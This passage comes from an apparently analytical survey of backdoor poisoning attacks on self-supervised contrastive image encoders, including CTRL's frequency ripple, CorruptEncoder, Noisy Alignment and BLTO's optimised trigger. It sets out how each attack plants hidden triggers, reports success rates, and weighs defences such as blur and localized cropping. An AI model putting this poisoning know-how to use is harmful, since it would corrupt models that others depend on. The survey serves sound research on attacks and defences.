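The first line rewards the encoder for recognising the same content in both views, and the second for recognising the same trigger. The cross terms in the third line compare the content of one view with the trigger in the other. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the encoder matches content and trigger perfectly, the first two lines add up to only 0.5. To raise the total to 1, the encoder has to give the trigger the same features as the content. If every picture with the trigger is a cat, the encoder has to give the trigger the features of a cat.

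The derivation also suggests why a poison-label attack would fail without labels. The attack adds its trigger to images from many classes, such as ships, dogs and lorries, so the cross terms associate the trigger with all of these classes without favouring any one.

The argument depends mostly on the mixing assumption. Li and colleagues say only that it holds approximately for encoders with a certain kind of linear behaviour, and they do not measure how well their own encoders satisfy it. Another problem is that contrastive training compares vectors after scaling them to length one, but the average of two different vectors of length one is shorter than that.

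Suppose that the features of the cat and the trigger are at right angles and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in both views. The two mixtures are identical, each with a length of about 0.71, and their dot product is 0.5. After scaling to unit length, their similarity is already 1, so pulling the trigger towards the cat cannot increase it. The derivation uses the unscaled dot product, which would increase with such a pull because it is still 0.5 short of 1.

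Some pull remains when the trigger is stronger in one view than in the other, which colour changes could cause. If the trigger's share is 0.5 in one view and 0.1 in the other, the scaled similarity is 0.78. The encoder can raise this similarity by giving the trigger the features of a cat or by ignoring the trigger. The algebra therefore sketches how a connection could arise but doesn't prove that training must create one.

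### A lower bound on the entanglement

Li and colleagues then estimate how similar a triggered picture of a ship should be to a clean picture of a cat. They further assume that a trained encoder gives the two views of any picture a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small, and that the alterations leave the trigger's features unchanged. They also assume that pictures from different classes have a similarity of about zero on average.

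The content and trigger products in the expansion cannot exceed 1. The cross terms therefore have to supply the rest of the required similarity:

$$
\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^{+}) + f(r)\cdot f(x^{+})\right] \ge 2\alpha(1-\alpha) - \epsilon
$$

Treating the two views as interchangeable and dividing by $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ gives

$$
f(x)\cdot f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}
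$$

Now add the trigger to a ship $\tilde{x}$. The ship's own content contributes nothing on average, and the trigger contributes its share $\alpha$ of the similarity just derived:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x} \oplus r)\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}
$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound takes these values:

| Trigger's share of the features, α | Lower bound on the similarity |
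|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 |

The bound is largest at $\alpha = 1-\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, where it equals $1-\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5 or more, the bound never rises above zero, so it is uninformative.

This curve is only a lower bound on similarity, so it does not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that entanglement rises and then falls because a trigger that is too strong dominates the features. A lower bound of −0.05 is compatible with a true similarity of −0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. The bound falls because the picture contributes almost nothing to the match when $\alpha$ is close to 1, so we can no longer infer from a good match how the encoder relates the trigger to the picture. If the two views matched perfectly, $\epsilon$ would be zero and the bound would equal $\alpha$, with no fall.

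The assumption that the trigger's features are the same in every view is also too strong for this attack, because turning a view grey removes a pattern that exists only in colour.

### Measuring the entanglement

The evidence for a rise and fall comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten altered copies of each. They added the trigger to another 1,000 images from all classes and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each among the altered copies. The entanglement ratio is the share of those neighbours that belong to the target class. Their later version, described in the first section, works the other way round.

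They repeated this with triggers of different strengths, using the same strength in training and testing. As the trigger became stronger, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell back to 0. An encoder that ignored the trigger should score about 10%, because about a tenth of the 1,000 images belong to the target class. The zero for very weak triggers is therefore probably approximate. The zero for very strong triggers is more meaningful, since it would mean that even triggered images of the target class had moved away from their own class.

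At medium strength, then, triggered pictures of every class had almost only target-class pictures around them. This is the worst outcome for the user, and the experiment shows it in the full feature space rather than in a two-dimensional plot.

The attack success rate reached 100%, stayed high for a while after the entanglement ratio had begun to drop, and then fell to 0 as well. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the classifier, which divides the whole feature space among the classes, so triggered images can move some distance from the target class before they cross a boundary. In networks trained with labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there, because the false labels tie the trigger to the target class wherever the images lie in feature space.

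The similar curves support the idea that entanglement causes the misclassification, but they do not confirm the formula. The experiment varied the ripple's strength in the image and did not measure the trigger's share of the features.

### Later tests and the effect of blur

If a trigger works because it survives in both views, changing the alterations should be able to stop it. Li and colleagues tried adding random noise to the training images. The attack kept a high success rate with noise of up to 16 steps out of 255. At 25 steps, the success rate fell to 16%, but accuracy also dropped by 2.1 points.

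Chen and colleagues carried out a more revealing test in 2025, training encoders on CTRL's poisoned images with and without blur. The table combines their results with those of Dai and colleagues, who repeated the attack in 2026 with trucks as the target:

| Test | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 without blur, Chen and colleagues | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 40.1% |
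| CIFAR-10 with blur, Chen and colleagues | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The original CIFAR-10 result holds up well under the same conditions. Three groups have found that SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam can all learn the ripple and associate it with a class. Chen and colleagues poisoned five times as many images as the other two groups, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

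Blur removed most of the effect. It averages neighbouring pixels, which erases fine ripples and leaves broad shapes nearly intact. A trigger that covers the whole picture is therefore protected from cropping but can still be weakened by blur. Huang and colleagues' SimCLR training included blur, so the test supports their explanation for this trigger. Li and colleagues had noted that broader waves make the attack both more effective and easier to see.

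With blur, the MoCo v2 encoder was 82.3% accurate on clean images and 63.7% accurate on triggered ones, but the trigger moved almost no images into the target class. The ripple still disturbed the features, but Chen and colleagues don't report a clean encoder's accuracy on the same triggered images, so the disturbance may not come from the poisoned training data.

The two later tests disagree about MoCo v2. Dai and colleagues found no backdoor and suggest that the slowly changing copy of the network used by MoCo v2 makes it less sensitive to such patterns. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BYOL also uses a slowly changing copy and the attack succeeded there. Chen and colleagues' attack reached 40.1% on MoCo v2 once they removed the blur that is part of its standard recipe, so a difference in alterations could account for the disagreement.

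In Dai and colleagues' test, the ripple raised the average similarity between unrelated CIFAR-10 images by 0.315 with SimCLR, 0.202 with SimSiam and 0.120 with BYOL. With MoCo v2 the rise was 0.007, no more than in encoders that had never seen the poisoned data. This MoCo v2 encoder had not learned the ripple, although another had apparently learned to respond to the random patch in the same test.

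Two later studies did not reproduce the attack's early success on ImageNet-100. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported rates of 20% to 39% for pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels. Dai and colleagues used 224×224 pixels and found rates close to chance with all four methods. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the trigger changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points, so those encoders did not respond to it. The random patch worked far better in the same tests, whereas Li and colleagues had found it less effective than the frequency pattern. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which uses CTRL to test a defence, also reduces ImageNet-100 to 64×64 pixels to match the original settings, so its results don't show whether the attack works at full size.

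Dai and colleagues think that a fixed disturbance becomes too thinly spread in a larger picture. They used a trained network to judge how different pictures looked with the trigger added, and measured a change of 0.093 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.00006 on ImageNet-100. An encoder can hardly learn a pattern that barely alters the picture, however well the pattern survives cropping. Blur may also explain the failure in the tests by Chen and colleagues, who report results without blur only for CIFAR-10. Training on full-size pictures without blur, with the ripple as visible as it was on CIFAR-10, would show whether faintness or blur matters more.

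## A trigger in one crop and the target object in the other

The patch and the frequency pattern work when the trigger survives in both views of a poisoned image. Random cropping can also link a trigger to a class. If a picture shows a dog on the left and the trigger on the right, one crop may contain only the dog and the other only the trigger. Training pulls these two views together like any other positive pair. To match them, the encoder has to represent the trigger and the dog similarly.

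When one crop contains only the trigger and the other only the dog, training directly rewards linking the two. Only the cross terms in Li and colleagues' derivation for the frequency pattern remain in this case. If both crops contain the trigger, the link arises only because the trigger appears exclusively with dogs.

Both views still come from one image file, but an attacker can build that file from two pictures. The pasted dog then acts much like a false label or caption, although the data contain neither.

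Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an attack called CorruptEncoder on this idea in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. Each poisoned image combines an object cut out of a target-class photograph, a patch as the trigger, and an unrelated scene as the background. They argue that the earlier patch attack linked the trigger only weakly to the target class because both views came from the same target-class photograph. Changing the background each time also keeps the encoder from linking the trigger to the object's original surroundings.

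### How often the crops separate

Zhang and colleagues calculate how often the two crops separate in this way. They assume that both crops are squares with sides of length $s$, placed independently. Let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that the first crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. If every crop size up to the picture's shorter side $S$ is equally likely, the overall probability is

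$$
p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds
$$

Take a picture 400 pixels wide and 200 high. The object fills the left half, and a 40-pixel trigger sits in the centre of the right half. The left edge of a 100-pixel crop can fall anywhere in a range of 300 pixels, and its top edge anywhere in a range of 100. The crop lies inside the object if its left edge falls in the first 100 pixels, so $p_1$ is one third. To contain the trigger and miss the object, the crop has to start within a range of 60 pixels in each direction:

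$$
p_2 = \frac{60 \times 60}{300 \times 100} = 0.12
$$

The product is 0.04. The first crop could equally well contain the trigger and the second the object, so the crops separate about 8% of the time. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Side of both crops | Crop lies inside the object | Crop contains the trigger but no object | Crops separate, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 43% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
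| 100 pixels | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| 120 pixels | 29% | 29% | 16% |
| 150 pixels | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 200 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small crops rarely contain the whole trigger, and large ones tend to include parts of both halves. Averaged over all crop sizes, the chance of a separated pair is about 4.5%. With 650 poisoned images and 200 passes through the data, training would include nearly 6,000 such pairs. This is only a rough estimate, because real training programs also vary the shape of the crops and usually exclude very small ones.

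The example uses the layout that Zhang and colleagues found best. They proved that the object should touch the picture's edge, that the trigger should be in the centre of the remaining space, and that a picture with the two side by side should be no taller than the object. They found numerically that the best picture width is about twice the object's width. A wider picture leaves more room for crops with only the trigger but makes crops inside the object rarer. In their experiments, the attack success rate also peaked at twice the object's width, which supports the idea that separated crops create the backdoor.

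### Results with three target objects

Zhang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, with 650 poisoned images (0.5%). CorruptEncoder used only three objects from the target class. For comparison, they ran the patch attack, the frequency pattern and PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that joins a target-class picture to another picture. The table gives the attack success rates they reported, averaged over three runs:

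| Classes in the test | CorruptEncoder | PoisonedEncoder | Frequency pattern | Patch on target-class photographs | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 96.2% | 76.7% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Another 100 ImageNet classes | 89.9% | 53.2% | 20.5% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 72.1% | 45.8% | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Flowers | 89% | 44.4% | 18% | 1% | 0% |

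In the second row, the target was the African hunting dog, which was not one of the 100 pretraining classes. The poisoned images contained only three examples of it, yet the classifier assigned about 90% of triggered images to that class. The attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time when Zhang and colleagues pretrained on SUN397, a dataset of scenes.

The encoder presumably learns to place the trigger near the three objects, and so near other members of their class if it represents the class well. But if the classifier misclassifies the three objects, the trigger will lead to the wrong class. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added pictures that join a target-class photograph to one of five others from the same class. With the total number of poisoned images unchanged, the attack's success rate on cat and dog breeds rose from 72.1% to 93.6%, and ten extra photographs raised it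 to 97.9%.

PoisonedEncoder was less consistent, succeeding only 7.3% of the time with Rottweilers as the target, against 90.6% for CorruptEncoder. Zhang and colleagues think PoisonedEncoder often linked the trigger to the repeated backgrounds of the target photographs rather than to the dogs. This is reasonable, but CorruptEncoder also used a different layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backgrounds.

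### Keeping the two crops close together

If the attack depends on separated crops, choosing crops close together should stop it. Zhang and colleagues call this defence localized cropping. The training program chooses the first crop as usual, enlarges it by a fraction $\delta$, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two views then usually show much the same part of the picture.

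| Cropping | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Localized, δ = 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| Localized, δ = 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized, δ = 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized, δ = 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |

This is the best evidence in the paper for how the attack works, because only the distance between the crops changed. It also shows why the defence reduces the encoder's accuracy. Matching distant parts of a photograph helps an encoder learn what belongs together, but it also links the trigger to the object. At $\delta = 0.5$, both the encoder's accuracy and the attack's strength recover almost completely.

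Two other changes to the training were less informative. Removing random cropping altogether reduced the success rate to 2%, about the same as for a clean encoder, but accuracy fell to 31%. Keeping the crops but removing the other alterations gave a success rate of 69.3%, so the attack works without colour changes or blur.

Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against their own attacks. It might not stop the original patch attack, where both views contain the dog and the patch. Keeping the crops close together could even help that attack by making the patch appear in both views more often. Under localized cropping, an encoder attacked with CorruptEncoder may still learn to detect the trigger without linking it to the target class. Accuracy on triggered images would help show whether it does, but Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on clean images.

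### Suppressing what else the picture shows

In 2025, Chen and colleagues argued that CorruptEncoder and the earlier attacks depend on a "fragile" link between the trigger and the target. Training connects the two only indirectly, when they happen to occur together in the augmented views, and the attacks do too little to weaken the other features of a triggered image. Their example is a triggered picture of a panda where the target is "dog". The classifier gives "panda" a probability of 54% and "dog" 32%, so the trigger has some effect but doesn't change the top prediction.

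They call this other content noise. Their attack, Noisy Alignment, is meant to make the encoder ignore the panda and the trees behind it whenever the trigger is present.

They derive the idea from an attacker who controls the training and can directly reward similarity between triggered pictures and target-class pictures. Let $u$ be the features of a target-class picture, scaled to length one, and $v$ those of a triggered panda. Split $v$ into a part of size $a$ in the direction of $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. Their similarity is then

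$$
\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}
$$

Training can increase the similarity by making $a$ larger, which Chen and colleagues call alignment, or by shrinking the remainder, which they call noise compression. If $a$ and the length of the remainder are both 0.5, the similarity is 0.71. Reducing the remainder's length to 0.1 raises the similarity to 0.98.

The formula doesn't prove that earlier attacks lacked a second objective, because contrastive training compares vectors of length one, for which $a^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2 = 1$, and increasing one part reduces the other. The more important difference is what surrounds the trigger. Noisy Alignment adds the trigger to photographs of other things and joins each one to a whole photograph from the target class. When one crop contains the triggered photograph and the other contains the target, training pushes the encoder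 to match, for example, a panda with the trigger to a dog.

The best layout is again two equal squares side by side, with the trigger in the centre of one. This is almost the same geometry as CorruptEncoder's, so it cannot explain much of the difference in their results. CorruptEncoder's trigger also appears with unrelated content, but that content is scenery. An encoder that learns to ignore scenery such as a street may not learn to ignore an object such as a panda, though neither paper tests this.

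### How well Noisy Alignment works

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images and on CIFAR-10 with about 2,500. They measured success at the end of training instead of choosing the best moment. They also ran a test called oracle poisoning, in which they controlled the training and directly paired triggered pictures with target-class pictures. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet-100:

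| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target-class photographs | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder with extra target photographs | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Oracle poisoning | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 72.6% to 85.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% to 69.2% for the patch. Among attacks that only add data, the only rate in the comparison higher than Noisy Alignment's was 77.6% on BYOL, from an attack that optimises the trigger itself.

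Accuracy on triggered images gives some support to the claim about noise. With SimSiam, CorruptEncoder's trigger reduced accuracy from 66.1% to 25.0%, but the classifier assigned only 26.1% of the images to the target class, so about half must have gone to other wrong classes. With Noisy Alignment, accuracy was 2.6% and the classifier assigned 97.1% of the images to the target class, so the rest of the picture had evidently lost most of its influence.

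The number of target-class pictures could also explain this result. Noisy Alignment used about as many target-class pictures as poisoned images, while Chen and colleagues gave CorruptEncoder the small set of reference pictures that its developers published. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment kept improving until it had about 1,000 target-class pictures, but it needed only about 200 pictures of other things. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same target pictures and change only what surrounds the trigger.

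The two groups also disagree about how strong the older attacks are. For MoCo v2 on the 100 classes used for pretraining, Zhang and colleagues reported 5.5% for the patch and 96.2% for CorruptEncoder. Chen and colleagues found 50.9% for the patch and 55.1% for CorruptEncoder, even though they used its improved version.

Training length may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They trained for 300 epochs, compared with 200 in the original MoCo v2 experiments. They suggest that the pressure to spread images apart gradually weakens the link between the trigger and the target pictures. Training length does not explain why the patch did so much better in their tests.

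Chen and colleagues also varied the settings of their own attack, mostly with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100:

- **Poisoning rate.** The attack succeeded 55% of the time at a rate of 0.2%, 85% at 0.5% and 95% at 1%.
- **Trigger size.** A patch 10 pixels wide almost never worked (0.2%). At 30 pixels the rate was 53.4%, and at 100 pixels it was 98.7%.
- **Network.** The rate was 84.8% for ResNet-18, 86.9% for the larger ResNet-50 and 90.5% for Swin-small, a vision transformer.
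- **Layout.** Using one fixed arrangement, such as the target picture always on the left, gave about 98%. Choosing among four arrangements at random gave 84.8%.

The layout result is surprising because all four arrangements are equally likely to put the trigger in one crop and the target object in the other. The crop calculation therefore leaves out something that affects the attack. Chen and colleagues kept the random arrangement because they expected it to generalise better.

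A trigger blended into the picture worked about as well as a patch, with success rates of 88.2% and 82.3%, so the attack does not require a compact trigger. The target class also did not have to be in the pretraining data. On MoCo v2, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time with target pictures from other ImageNet classes and 42.9% of the time with target pictures from CIFAR-10.

Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, finding that Noisy Alignment's results varied little across datasets and training methods, while CorruptEncoder's depended heavily on the attacker knowing which task the encoder would later perform. That dependence is less clear in Zhang and colleagues' own tests of CorruptEncoder, where one poisoned encoder gave success rates of about 90% on three different tasks, although all three included the target class.

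### Why the one-view control failed

In all these separated pairs, only one view contains the trigger. Yet when *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* tested a patch in one view only, the backdoor almost disappeared. Oracle poisoning provides the closest comparison, because it also used MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 and also controlled what each view contained:

| Experiment | View with the trigger | Other view | Attack success rate |
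|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch attack, 2021 | Target-class photograph | Same photograph, also with the trigger | 9.3% |
| One-view control, 2021 | Target-class photograph | Same photograph without the trigger | 1.1% |
| Oracle poisoning, 2025 | Photograph of something else | Target-class photograph without the trigger | 97.3% |

The table describes the images before cropping, so the patch may be missing from some views in the first two rows. The rates also come from different research groups, and Chen and colleagues' version of the ordinary patch attack had a much higher rate, 50.9%. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is too large to attribute to differences between groups alone.

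In the control, the triggered view still showed the dog. Li and colleagues' assumption that an encoder mixes the features of the trigger and the picture helps to show why this matters. Let $\alpha$ be the trigger's share of the features and $c$ the similarity between the trigger's features and those of a dog. Assume that the encoder recognises dogs perfectly and that unrelated pictures have a similarity of zero. The similarity of the two views is then

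$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one-view control:}\quad & (1-\alpha) + \alpha c \\
\text{separated crops:}\quad & \alpha c
\end{aligned}
$$

In the control, an encoder can reach a similarity of 1 by ignoring the trigger, which makes $\alpha$ zero. With separated crops, ignoring the trigger leaves the similarity at zero, so to raise it the encoder has to give the trigger the features of a dog and let the trigger outweigh the rest of the picture. These two changes correspond to alignment and noise compression. This sketch relies on the same untested mixing assumption, but it accounts for both results without contradiction.

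The position of the patch matters too. In the control, Saha and colleagues still cropped both views at random, but the patch was probably close to the dog, so few crops would have contained the patch but none of the dog. Those few crops might explain why the control still produced more false positives than clean encoders did.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues discuss the control. Chen and colleagues come closest to explaining it in an appendix, where they warn that other content shared by the two views can become a shortcut, so that training neglects the link to the trigger. The shared dog in the control fits this description. But the views in the ordinary patch attack also share a dog, and that attack still worked in their tests. The warning therefore applies to attacks that need separated crops, not to every way an encoder can learn a trigger.

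One of their defences against the ordinary patch attack made every crop cover at least 80% of the picture, so both views should usually have contained the trigger and much of the target photograph. If appearing together in both views were enough, a backdoor should still have formed, but the success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, so the encoder may have been too poor to learn the link between trigger and target. The trigger was also always next to a photograph of something else, which could have weakened its association with the target.

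The simplest way to settle the conflict would be to repeat the 2021 control with the dog erased from the patched copy, which none of the three papers does. If the visible dog let the encoder ignore the trigger, erasing the dog should make the attack much stronger.

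## Triggers optimized for label-free training

The patches and ripples in these attacks were fixed patterns that the attackers chose before training. An attacker can also search for a pattern that label-free training is likely to learn. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fitted a trigger to one encoder that was already trained. The trigger failed, and they suspected this was because the defender trains a new encoder.

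*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BLTO, an attack that trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder on poisoned images and keeps adjusting the trigger as the stand-in learns. The attacker influences the victim's training only through the poisoned images, which make up 1% of the data and all belong to the target class.

### Simulating the victim's training

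BLTO's trigger comes from a small network called a generator, which takes a picture and returns a slightly altered copy. It can change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the change depends on the picture. The attacker looks for the generator settings $\psi$ that solve

$$
\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\; f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big) \right]
\quad \text{where} \quad
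\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_b}\, \mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta')
$$

Here $g_\psi(x)$ is a picture $x$ with the trigger added, $x_r$ is a clean picture from the target class, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random crops and colour changes. $S$ measures the similarity of two feature vectors. $D_b$ is the training set after the generator has poisoned some target-class pictures, and $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ is an ordinary label-free loss.

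The right-hand side is the inner problem, in which the victim trains an encoder $f_\theta$ on the poisoned data the attacker supplies. The left-hand side is the outer problem, which represents the attacker's goal. If the target class is "truck", the attacker wants the encoder to give an image of a ship with the trigger the features of a truck.

An exact solution would need a complete pretraining run for every trigger the attacker considers. Sun and colleagues instead alternate between a few steps of training the encoder and a few of adjusting the generator. They also restart the encoder regularly to escape poor solutions. Restarting should also stop the trigger from depending on one set of weights, the weakness that Huang and colleagues suspected in their own trigger.

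BLTO simulates training because poisoned images change the encoder that learns from them. A trigger fitted to a finished encoder exploits how that encoder already responds. During a new training run, blurring may erase the trigger, or the training objective, which separates different images, may push the poisoned ones apart. The simulation exposes the trigger to both effects while the attacker can still change it.

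### Results on three datasets

Sun and colleagues used SimSiam as the stand-in and then attacked encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among clean, correctly labelled images, so the labels could not have created the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rates they reported in 2024. Chance is again about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other datasets.

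| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frequency pattern | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20.8% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | BLTO | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Frequency pattern | 53.5% | 85.7% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 33.6% | 41.6% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
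| ImageNet-100 | Frequency pattern | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 6.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% |

BLTO's lead over the frequency pattern on CIFAR-10 is probably overstated here, because Li et al. and Dai et al. both found much higher rates for that pattern with the same three methods. Sun et al. attribute the difference from Li et al.'s results to their own better training recipe, which gave encoders about 90% accuracy instead of 80%.

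BLTO's own results depend less on the victim's choices. The attack succeeded on 87% to 93% of CIFAR-10 images with seven networks that differed from the stand-in, and on 82.7% of ImageNet-100 images with a vision transformer. The stand-in's training method mattered more, as the CIFAR-10 rates fell to between 72% and 76% when Sun and colleagues used BYOL for the simulation.

In the main experiments, the attacker optimised the trigger on the victim's dataset, although he is supposed to know nothing about the victim's data. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested victims who pretrained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with all the poisoned images coming from CIFAR-10. The attack success rate stayed above 95% and was highest, at 99.4%, when CIFAR-10 supplied only 1% of the images. At that share, every CIFAR-10 image must have been a poisoned truck, so the encoder saw no clean trucks from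 that dataset.

On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, adding blur to the victim's training barely changed BLTO's success rate, which went from 98.6% to 99.1%, but cut the frequency pattern's rate from 35.6% to 1.0%. The stand-in's training had included blur, so BLTO's search had already eliminated patterns that blur erases. The frequency pattern's drop also suggests that blur was an important reason for its later failures on ImageNet-100.

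Dai and colleagues repeated the attack on ImageNet-100 in 2026. BLTO still had a fairly high success rate, about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10, but the patch and the frequency pattern did not.

### Does a trigger survive retraining?

Sun and colleagues also tested the method without each half in turn. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for these tests and for Narcissus, a clean-label attack designed for training with labels. They let Narcissus change each pixel by up to 32 steps, four times BLTO's limit.

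| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLTO | 91.3% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| Optimised without simulated training | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Simulated training, trigger not optimised | 12.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Narcissus | 73.0% | 58.6% | 3.5% |

The BYOL figure for full BLTO is 2.4 points higher than in the main results, a small difference beside the others.

The second row is closest to the experiment by Huang and colleagues, since the trigger was fitted to an encoder that did not adapt to it. With SimSiam, the trigger lost nearly all its effect, as their explanation predicts. With SimCLR and BYOL, it still succeeded most of the time. A trigger fitted to one encoder can therefore still work against a newly trained one, though simulating the training makes the trigger much more reliable. Sun and colleagues do not say how they prepared the encoder for this test, and an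 untrained one would have been a poor basis for fitting the trigger.

Something besides retraining probably contributed to the failure Huang and colleagues reported, because their trigger was meant to form a separate cluster and they measured success only after the whole defence had run.

These papers don't compare the two triggers under the same conditions. Sun and colleagues tested BLTO against seven defences, but not against DBD, and they don't discuss the earlier adaptive attack. DBD's filter might well fail against BLTO. The poisoned images show real trucks labelled "truck", and the encoder places them among other trucks, so they should have a low loss and be classed as trustworthy. The final stage would then retrain the encoder on images that carry the trigger.

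### Alignment and the spread of features

To find out why BLTO works better than a fixed trigger, Sun and colleagues followed the features of triggered images during training. They took triggered copies of CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes and compared the average of their features, $C_{\text{trig}}$, with the average $C_k$ of each clean class:

$$
S_N = \frac{S(C_{\text{trig}}, C_{\text{target}})}{\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k} S(C_{\text{trig}}, C_k)}
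$$

If an encoder ignored the trigger, the value should be about 1, because the triggered copies would be spread across the classes like the originals. With SimCLR, only BLTO reached a high value. The value compares averages, which can hide differences between individual images, but the t-SNE plot also showed BLTO's triggered images overlapping the truck images.

They then measured two quantities on the poisoned training images. In their usual form, these are

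$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(t_1(x)) - f(t_2(x))\rVert^2,
\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2}
$$

with all vectors scaled to length one. The alignment loss is low when two views of one image have similar features. The uniformity loss is low when different images, $x$ and $x'$, are well spread out. If every image had the same features, it would be 0. If every pair were at right angles, it would be −4.

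BLTO gave a lower alignment loss than the patch and the frequency pattern, which means the two views of a poisoned truck matched more closely. Its uniformity loss was clearly higher because the poisoned trucks stayed closer to one another. The results were similar for BYOL and SimSiam.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a good trigger has to resist the pressure to spread images apart, because that pressure weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. They think BLTO's trigger does so because it varies from image to image. The measurements are compatible with this, but any trigger the encoder has learned well would draw the poisoned images together, so the high uniformity loss may be a result of the attack's success and not its cause. Optimising one fixed pattern in the same way would show whether the variation matters.

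### A learned trigger or a resemblance?

BLTO's trigger can look a little like the target class. For the target "nautilus", Sun and colleagues show a trigger with faint tentacle-like shapes across the whole picture. They see this as a strength because the pattern fits the target class and is hard to remove by cropping or blurring.

It also makes the result harder to interpret. An encoder trained only on clean images might treat tentacle-like shapes as a sign of a nautilus, in which case the poisoned data would explain little of the response. Sun and colleagues report success rates close to chance for clean encoders, which would rule this out if they used BLTO's trigger, but their table doesn't name the trigger.

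Distillation results are one reason the question remains open. Saha and colleagues trained a student encoder to copy a poisoned one on clean images, and the student retained almost none of the poisoned encoder's response to the patch. When Sun and colleagues distilled a BLTO-poisoned encoder using the clean CIFAR-10 training set, the attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 81.1%.

The student had never seen the trigger, so its response must have come from features it learned from clean images. Ordinary trucks and the trigger may share those features. Poisoning may have strengthened them, but we cannot determine whether it did from the failure of unoptimised triggers. BLTO shows that an attacker can defeat label-free training by changing only the data, but its success rate may reflect both a learned trigger feature and a weakness that existed before poisoning. Testing the final trigger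 on several clean encoders would separate the two.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary alteration

BLTO's search favours patterns that still work after cropping, recolouring and blurring. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* examines the opposite case, faint triggers that resemble those changes.

A trigger that makes pictures slightly yellow is hard for an encoder to learn in label-free training. The training produces yellower and bluer views of a clean ship and pulls their features together, so the encoder learns to give the ship the same features whatever the tint. It learns this from nearly every image in the dataset, but could learn that yellow means "truck" only from the poisoned ones. A blur trigger has the same problem if the training uses blur.

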